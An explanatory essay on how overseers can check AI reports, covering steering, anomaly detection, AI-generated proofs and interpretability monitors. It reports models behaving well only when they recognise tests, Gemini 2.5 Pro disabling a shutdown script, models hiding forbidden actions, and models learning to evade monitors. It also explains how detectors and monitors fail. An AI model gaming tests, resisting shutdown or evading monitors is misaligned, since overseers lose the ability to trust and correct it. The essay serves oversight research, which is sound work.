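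Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe how Anthropic used steering to check Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The researchers suspected that the model was recognising the tests and behaving well to pass them. They computed a vector for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations. The rate rose to about 8%, so the 0% was misleading.

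It is hard to be sure that such a change comes from the reported content rather than from a side effect of the steering. In the same work, several other vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test but did not lead it to attempt blackmail. If all these vectors had only removed the model's awareness of being tested, they should have had similar effects.

Steering can also fail when the report is accurate. Goel, Kauvar and Turner, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026, report that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether changing the feature will steer the model. Changing a feature with weak connections may therefore have little effect, even if the feature carries real information.

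The overseer also has to know what effect to expect. Removing "failing seal" should change the advice about the pump, but nobody knows what should happen after removing a concept that has no name. Researchers can sometimes work backwards from the effect. In a project on why language models invent facts, they found sparse autoencoder features that seemed to track whether the model knew anything about a given person or thing. Changing these features made the model invent answers when it would otherwise have admitted ignorance, or claim not to know the answers to simple questions. The researchers could interpret this because they already knew what an invented answer looks like.

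Even a perfect steering result is no evidence that the model's belief about the seal is true. If the model had misread a pressure gauge, removing its false belief would change the recommendation just as removing a true one would.

### Predicting new cases

A correct report should also help the overseer predict what the model will do next. Nanda, Engels and colleagues recommend making these predictions about behaviour, because a claim about what a feature means is too easy to confirm with more claims about features.

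In their own example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems on a computer and had been told that it would be shut down after it asked for the next problem. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt explicitly asked it to allow the shutdown. The model's written reasoning suggested that this apparent self-preservation was really confusion, because the model could not both finish the problems and let the shutdown happen. If so, a clearer prompt should solve the problem. When the researchers added that shutdown took absolute priority, the model complied every time.

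The researchers did not need to read any activations for this, so a correct prediction is evidence that the tool read the model's internal state only if someone with just the transcript would have predicted something else. NLAs' predictions about the effects of prompt edits have not yet passed that test.

Rare failures are harder to predict and test for. If a model behaves as predicted in 300 independent trials, the overseer can be 95% confident that it does otherwise less than 1% of the time, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. Reaching the same confidence about a one-in-a-million failure would take about three million trials. The calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use, which is doubtful for a model that can recognise a test. Some predictions, such as what a model would do with control of a power grid, are too dangerous to test.

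### Agreement between methods

Two tools that give the same report provide better evidence than one, if they make different mistakes. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the waterworks model expects the seal to fail. Each tool reports that expectation in 60% of the cases where the model has it and 3% of the cases where it doesn't, so one report multiplies the odds by 20 and raises the probability to 17%. A second report, from an unrelated tool, multiplies the odds by 20 again and raises the probability to 80%. But if the second tool always makes the same mistakes as the first, the probability stays at 17%.

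Many explainers are more closely related than they look. Activation oracles and NLA verbalizers both start as copies of the target model, so they may misuse the same words or make the same guesses from the same text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore also checked their findings about Claude Opus 4.6 by using other interpretability techniques and varying the prompts. These checks can fail for different reasons. Nanda, Engels and colleagues say they used to think methods that read a model's internals were more rigorous than methods that only observe its behaviour. They now think both can mislead, and that rigour comes from trying to disprove a hypothesis and combining several kinds of evidence.

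Agreement between tools that read the same model cannot show that the model is right. The engineers would need evidence from outside the model, such as the output of another system trained on different pumps.

One way to estimate the figures of 60% and 3% is to test the tool on models with planted knowledge. Such tests measure how often the tool finds something that is there and how often it reports something that isn't. Nanda, Engels and colleagues point to a study in which Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal, and researchers who had not been told the goal tried to discover it.

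An error rate measured on planted knowledge may not apply to knowledge a model acquired by itself. Nanda, Engels and colleagues warn that artificial models can have quirks that real ones lack, and that researchers can tune a tool too closely to its test. For example, a lie detector that responds only to sentences like "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a badly designed test and miss every strategic lie. Researchers also cannot plant a concept that nobody has, so they cannot use this method to measure a tool's error rate on such concepts.

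### When a computer can check every step

In mathematics, people can sometimes be sure of a result they do not understand. One example is the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, for which the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced an AI proof in November 2026. The conjecture concerns whether a quantum computer can answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs.

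PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) explains the mathematics with a dial connected to on-off switches. The switches are the bits of the data, and the dial shows the probability that the quantum computer answers yes. This probability is a polynomial $f$ in the bits, with values between 0 and 1. Its degree $d$, the largest number of bits multiplied together in any term, is at most twice the number of looks. The influence of bit $i$ is the average squared change in the dial when someone flips that bit:

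$$\mathrm{Inf}_i(f) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[(f(x) - f(x^{(i)}))^2\big],$$

where $x^{(i)}$ is the data $x$ with bit $i$ flipped. The conjecture is that there is a constant $c$ such that, for every such polynomial,

$$\max_i\ \mathrm{Inf}_i(f) \ \ge\ \left(\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{d}\right)^{c},$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(f)$ is the variance of the dial's reading. In PSI's example with four bits,

$$f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x_4 + 0.2x_1x_2 + 0.1x_3.$$

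Flipping bit 4 always changes the reading by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Bit 3 has an influence of 0.01, and bits 1 and 2 have 0.02 each because each matters only when the other is on. Under the conjecture, some bit always has at least a modest influence, however many bits there are. An ordinary computer can therefore keep reading the most influential remaining bit until the rest hardly matter. This takes more looks than the quantum computer needs, but not exponentially more.

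Human experts had already made a mistake on this problem. According to an update to Aaronson's *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein retracted a proof after another mathematician found an apparently fatal flaw in one step.

PSI found the new proof with a research system that used a non-public Anthropic model. The system had a complete proof on the third day, and PSI checked it with Lean, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. Four Stanford researchers, who had proved a special case in August, then studied the full proof and sent comments. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he had not yet understood the proof of his own conjecture, but believed it because of the Lean certificate and because experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

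The certificate alone would have been good evidence, and for some proofs it may be the only evidence people can have for a while. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof by Anthropic models runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. A person reading one line per second without sleeping would need more than six months to finish it.

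A certificate guarantees only that a formal statement follows from accepted axioms. Someone still has to check that the statement means what people think it means, and readers can still misunderstand the result. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist, told his 137,000 followers that the new theorem had ended "the dream of quantum supremacy". Aaronson replied that the theorem rules out only one kind of quantum advantage, which he had never expected to exist, and has no effect on Shor's algorithm for factoring numbers.

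Most oversight questions cannot have a certificate. Nobody has a formal definition of deception that covers every case, and nobody can prove from axioms whether a real seal will fail. An overseer could in principle prove something about the network's calculations, as Wu and colleagues did for their small networks. But they had a table of correct answers for every possible input, and no such table exists for "Is this plan safe?" A proof that a model follows a written specification would not show that the specification forbids everything harmful.

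### Letting a stronger AI do the explaining

An overseer who cannot follow a report might ask a more capable AI to investigate and explain it. The AI could run steering experiments, compare thousands of activations, and answer follow-up questions about the pump.

Mathematicians have already used AI this way. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central conjecture about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. The proof had a Lean certificate, but Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that people had apparently understood almost none of the proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture for years and found the write-up nearly unreadable. Over the next few weeks she studied it with several colleagues and GPT-6 Astra. By the end of the month she could explain the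 proof's main innovation, a new code construction, in a talk that Aaronson announced on his blog.

If GPT-6 Astra had explained a step wrongly, the theorem would still have been true, and the mathematicians could have checked the explanation against the proof. The waterworks engineers have no such check. If they cannot judge the explainer's account of the seal, they have to trust the explainer, which is itself a neural network with latent knowledge. An explainer much weaker than the target model may miss what matters, and if it is equally strong, the engineers may need another tool to check that it is reporting everything. A chain of five explainers that each pass on a claim correctly 95% of the time would deliver it intact only 77% of the time if their errors were independent.

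Rewarding another AI for finding mistakes in the explanation could help, since confirming a mistake is often easier than finding one. This works only if that AI can demonstrate the mistake in steps the overseer can follow. If the engineers reward explanations they find convincing, they bring back the human simulator problem, because training would favour whatever people already find plausible.

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that a model should teach its user over the course of a conversation. The paper calls a method agentic if it "proactively assists" the user's understanding by building a mental model of what the user knows and misunderstands, which helps the user build a better mental model of the AI. In a simple version, the model might remember that a user has never heard of gravitational waves and explain them before using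 the term. A more elaborate version could keep an organised map of everything the user understands or is confused about.

Conversation works particularly well for a concept that a teacher can build out of simpler ones. A fixed description long enough for a beginner is too long for an expert, while a teacher can notice that an engineer understands pressure but not metal fatigue and start there. Conversation helps less with a concept that has no usable definition. As with the teachability filter in the AlphaZero study, the overseer also cannot tell how much the teacher left out because it could not be taught.

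A deceptive model could also use a detailed picture of a user's misunderstandings to choose false explanations that the user would accept. The overseer therefore needs a test that does not depend on how convincing the lesson felt. For example, after the lesson, the engineers could predict the model's recommendations for pumps it had not discussed with them. If their predictions improved more than those of engineers given an equally fluent but irrelevant lesson, the first group would have learned something about the model. They would still need evidence from real pumps to know whether the model was right.

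### Flagging unusual reasons

An overseer may not need an explanation to know that something needs attention. Mechanistic anomaly detection is an attempt to flag outputs that a model produces for unusual reasons, without translating those reasons into human terms. Christiano set out the idea in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), a follow-up to the work on the diamond in the vault.

The method starts with a set of predictions made when nobody has tampered with the cameras. The overseer looks for the normal reason why the predicted video shows the diamond, which is that the diamond stays where it is and the cameras record it. For each new plan, the overseer tests whether the same reason explains the prediction. If the predicted video shows the diamond because of a screen in front of the camera, the reason is different and the overseer rejects the plan, even if nobody knows there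 is a screen.

In the simplest detectors, "reason" just means a pattern in the activations. The overseer computes the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the activations on the trusted cases, then scores a new activation $h$ by

$$s(h) = (h-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu).$$

The covariance records which numbers usually rise and fall together. For example, suppose two numbers each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. One rises when the video shows the diamond, and the other rises when the diamond is on its pedestal. The activation (1.5, 1.5) scores 2.4, while (1.5, −1.5) scores 45. Each number is equally far from its mean in both activations, but in the second, one is high while the other is low, which almost never happens in the trusted cases. The overseer can notice this without knowing what either number represents.

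The Alignment Research Center wants a deeper definition of a reason, because a network could do something harmful while its activations stay within their usual range. Its researchers are trying to formalise heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity by assuming that things are unrelated until somebody finds a connection. Suppose two cameras each fail to show the diamond on 1% of nights. If these failures were unrelated, they would coincide on one night in 10,000, but they coincide on about one in 100 because both cameras are pointed at the same diamond. If a plan leads the predictor to expect matching pictures because one program will control both cameras, the usual explanation for their agreement no longer applies. No one has yet turned this approach into a working detector for large models. In Filan (2023), Mark Xu, one of its developers, discusses the approach and the difficulty of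 relating anomalies to bad behaviour.

Tests of simpler detectors have had mixed results. The tool that Mallen and colleagues used to flag unusual answers worked well on their quirky models. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tested detectors on such models using many kinds of internal features and scoring rules. Some detectors worked very well on some tasks, but none worked reliably on all of them. The paper concludes that they may suit low-stakes uses but need to improve before high-stakes use. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* found that methods based on a network's mechanisms did not consistently beat baselines that used only its activations.

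In the same update, the researchers found that detectors did better when they judged a batch of cases together, as we would expect statistically. If anomalous cases score half a standard deviation higher on average, a detector that compares one anomalous case with one normal case ranks them correctly only 64% of the time, but one that compares averages over 100 cases of each kind is almost always right. Judging cases in batches doesn't help, though, if a single theft is enough to lose the diamond. The researchers also found it fairly easy to detect images altered to fool a classifier, but they did not test whether an attacker could fool the detector too.

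Harmless novelty causes false alarms. Suppose one in 10,000 of a system's actions involves tampering, and a detector catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. In a million actions, it would flag 95 cases of tampering and about 10,000 ordinary ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. If the overseer can block every flagged action, the system loses 1% of its useful work, which is a worthwhile trade. If someone has to investigate each alarm, they have no explanation to help them.

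Vaniver, commenting on Christiano's post, objected that in the typical important case we want the system to do things for unusual reasons. A system that knows more than its overseers is valuable partly because it can find plans that nobody has tried. If a waterworks model stopped the pump because it detected a new kind of seal failure, its reason would be unusual, and the engineers could not tell from a detector whether that reason was a discovery or a fault. The trusted cases must also be free of tampering. If thieves were already fooling the cameras when the overseer collected the trusted cases, the detector would treat theft as normal.

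### Whether familiar questions are enough

People who work on oversight disagree about how much of a model's knowledge an overseer needs. One view is that the important questions involve concepts people already have, such as whether a model is deceiving its user, pursuing a hidden goal or behaving well only because it recognises a test. Christiano, Cotra and Xu wanted narrow answers about the diamond, not an account of the thief's technology. The Sonnet 4.5 audit supports this view, since researchers discovered that their tests had become unreliable even though they understood very little of what was happening inside the model. Nanda, Engels and colleagues conclude from such cases that useful work does not require deep understanding.

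The opposing view is that an overseer may need the knowledge it lacks to tell whether an action is harmful. When manufacturers introduced CFCs as refrigerants around 1930, they could truthfully say that the chemicals were neither poisonous nor flammable. Scientists did not work out until the 1970s that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. An honest AI in 1930 that knew this chemistry would have passed any test for deception, but nobody would have thought to ask it about ozone.

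The final harm in this example was familiar, since people in 1930 knew what skin cancer was. An overseer who asked "Will this cause disease in fifty years?" could have received a useful answer without learning the chemistry. This favours the first view, but only if the overseer asks a broad enough question and the explainer connects it to the right part of the model's knowledge. The broader the question, the more the answer depends on how the explainer interprets it. Some harms may be hard to state even broadly, such as the loss of something people would value only after they understood it.

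Part of the disagreement is about which systems to prepare for. Nanda, Engels and colleagues want their work to pay off within about ten years, and they give particular weight to the possibility of very advanced AI within two to five. They still think complete understanding of networks is worth pursuing as one bet among several, but they see little sign of it succeeding soon. Nanda told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that he sees no way to understand deeply and reliably what AIs are thinking.

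*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique of the DeepMind programme, argues that judging interpretability by its performance on practical tasks selects for whatever beats simpler methods, whether or not it produces understanding. It cites NLAs as an example, because users can't trace which part of an activation led to an explanation, and the verbalizer may invent the thought they want to monitor. Nanda, Engels and colleagues answer that a practical task can itself test understanding, as the search for a hidden goal does. Their answer is convincing for goals that somebody can describe in advance, but weaker for the CFC case, where a good test would have needed the missing chemistry.

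For today's models, the familiar questions seem better to start with, because developers have caught models deceiving people and covering up what they did. Those questions become less adequate as systems act in areas where people can't foresee the consequences, because even a detector that finds every lie would not protect anyone from a plan whose dangers the overseer never thought to ask about.

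### What the laboratories do now

Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on safety work that can produce results within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey gives two practical reasons for this focus. First, models do more of their thinking without writing it down, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less informative to a monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's. Second, AI systems have directed cyberattacks at real people and computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so investigators need to find out what a model was representing when it acted.

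Lindsey also reports that tools that translate activations into text are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A readout can give investigators a hypothesis or prompt them to look at a conversation more closely, but their conclusions need support from other evidence. This is a sensible way to use a tool that often produces false claims, because relying on a false assurance could do much more harm than following a false lead, which wastes some time.

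Google DeepMind's team began a similar shift earlier. It recommends trying the simplest methods first, including prompting, reading a model's written reasoning, steering, and probes, which can also serve as monitors that need little compute. The team reduced its work on sparse autoencoders after the autoencoders did worse than expected on practical tasks. It still considers them powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but once researchers know what they want to study, it prefers to collect data and build a targeted test.

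A readout is most useful if developers do not train the model to make it look good. Suppose a model gives 100 deceptive answers and a monitor flags 80 of them. Developers then train the model to avoid being flagged, until the monitor flags only 4. The model may now give about 5 deceptive answers, with the monitor still catching 80% of them. Or it may still give 100, having learned to represent the deception in a way the monitor mostly misses. The monitor flags 4 answers in both cases, so its output doesn't show which happened. Dubach warns in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that rewarding benign-looking NLA readouts would encourage models to satisfy the reader.

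In experiments with lie detectors, such training has made models more honest under some conditions and more evasive under others. Results were better when the detector caught most lies and training kept the model close to its earlier behaviour. But developers can confirm that a model has become more honest only if they have another way to detect its lies, which is a reason to keep at least one readout entirely out of training. They also have to be careful about using that readout to choose between versions of a model. If they train 20 versions and release the one it flags least, they may have chosen the one best at evading it.
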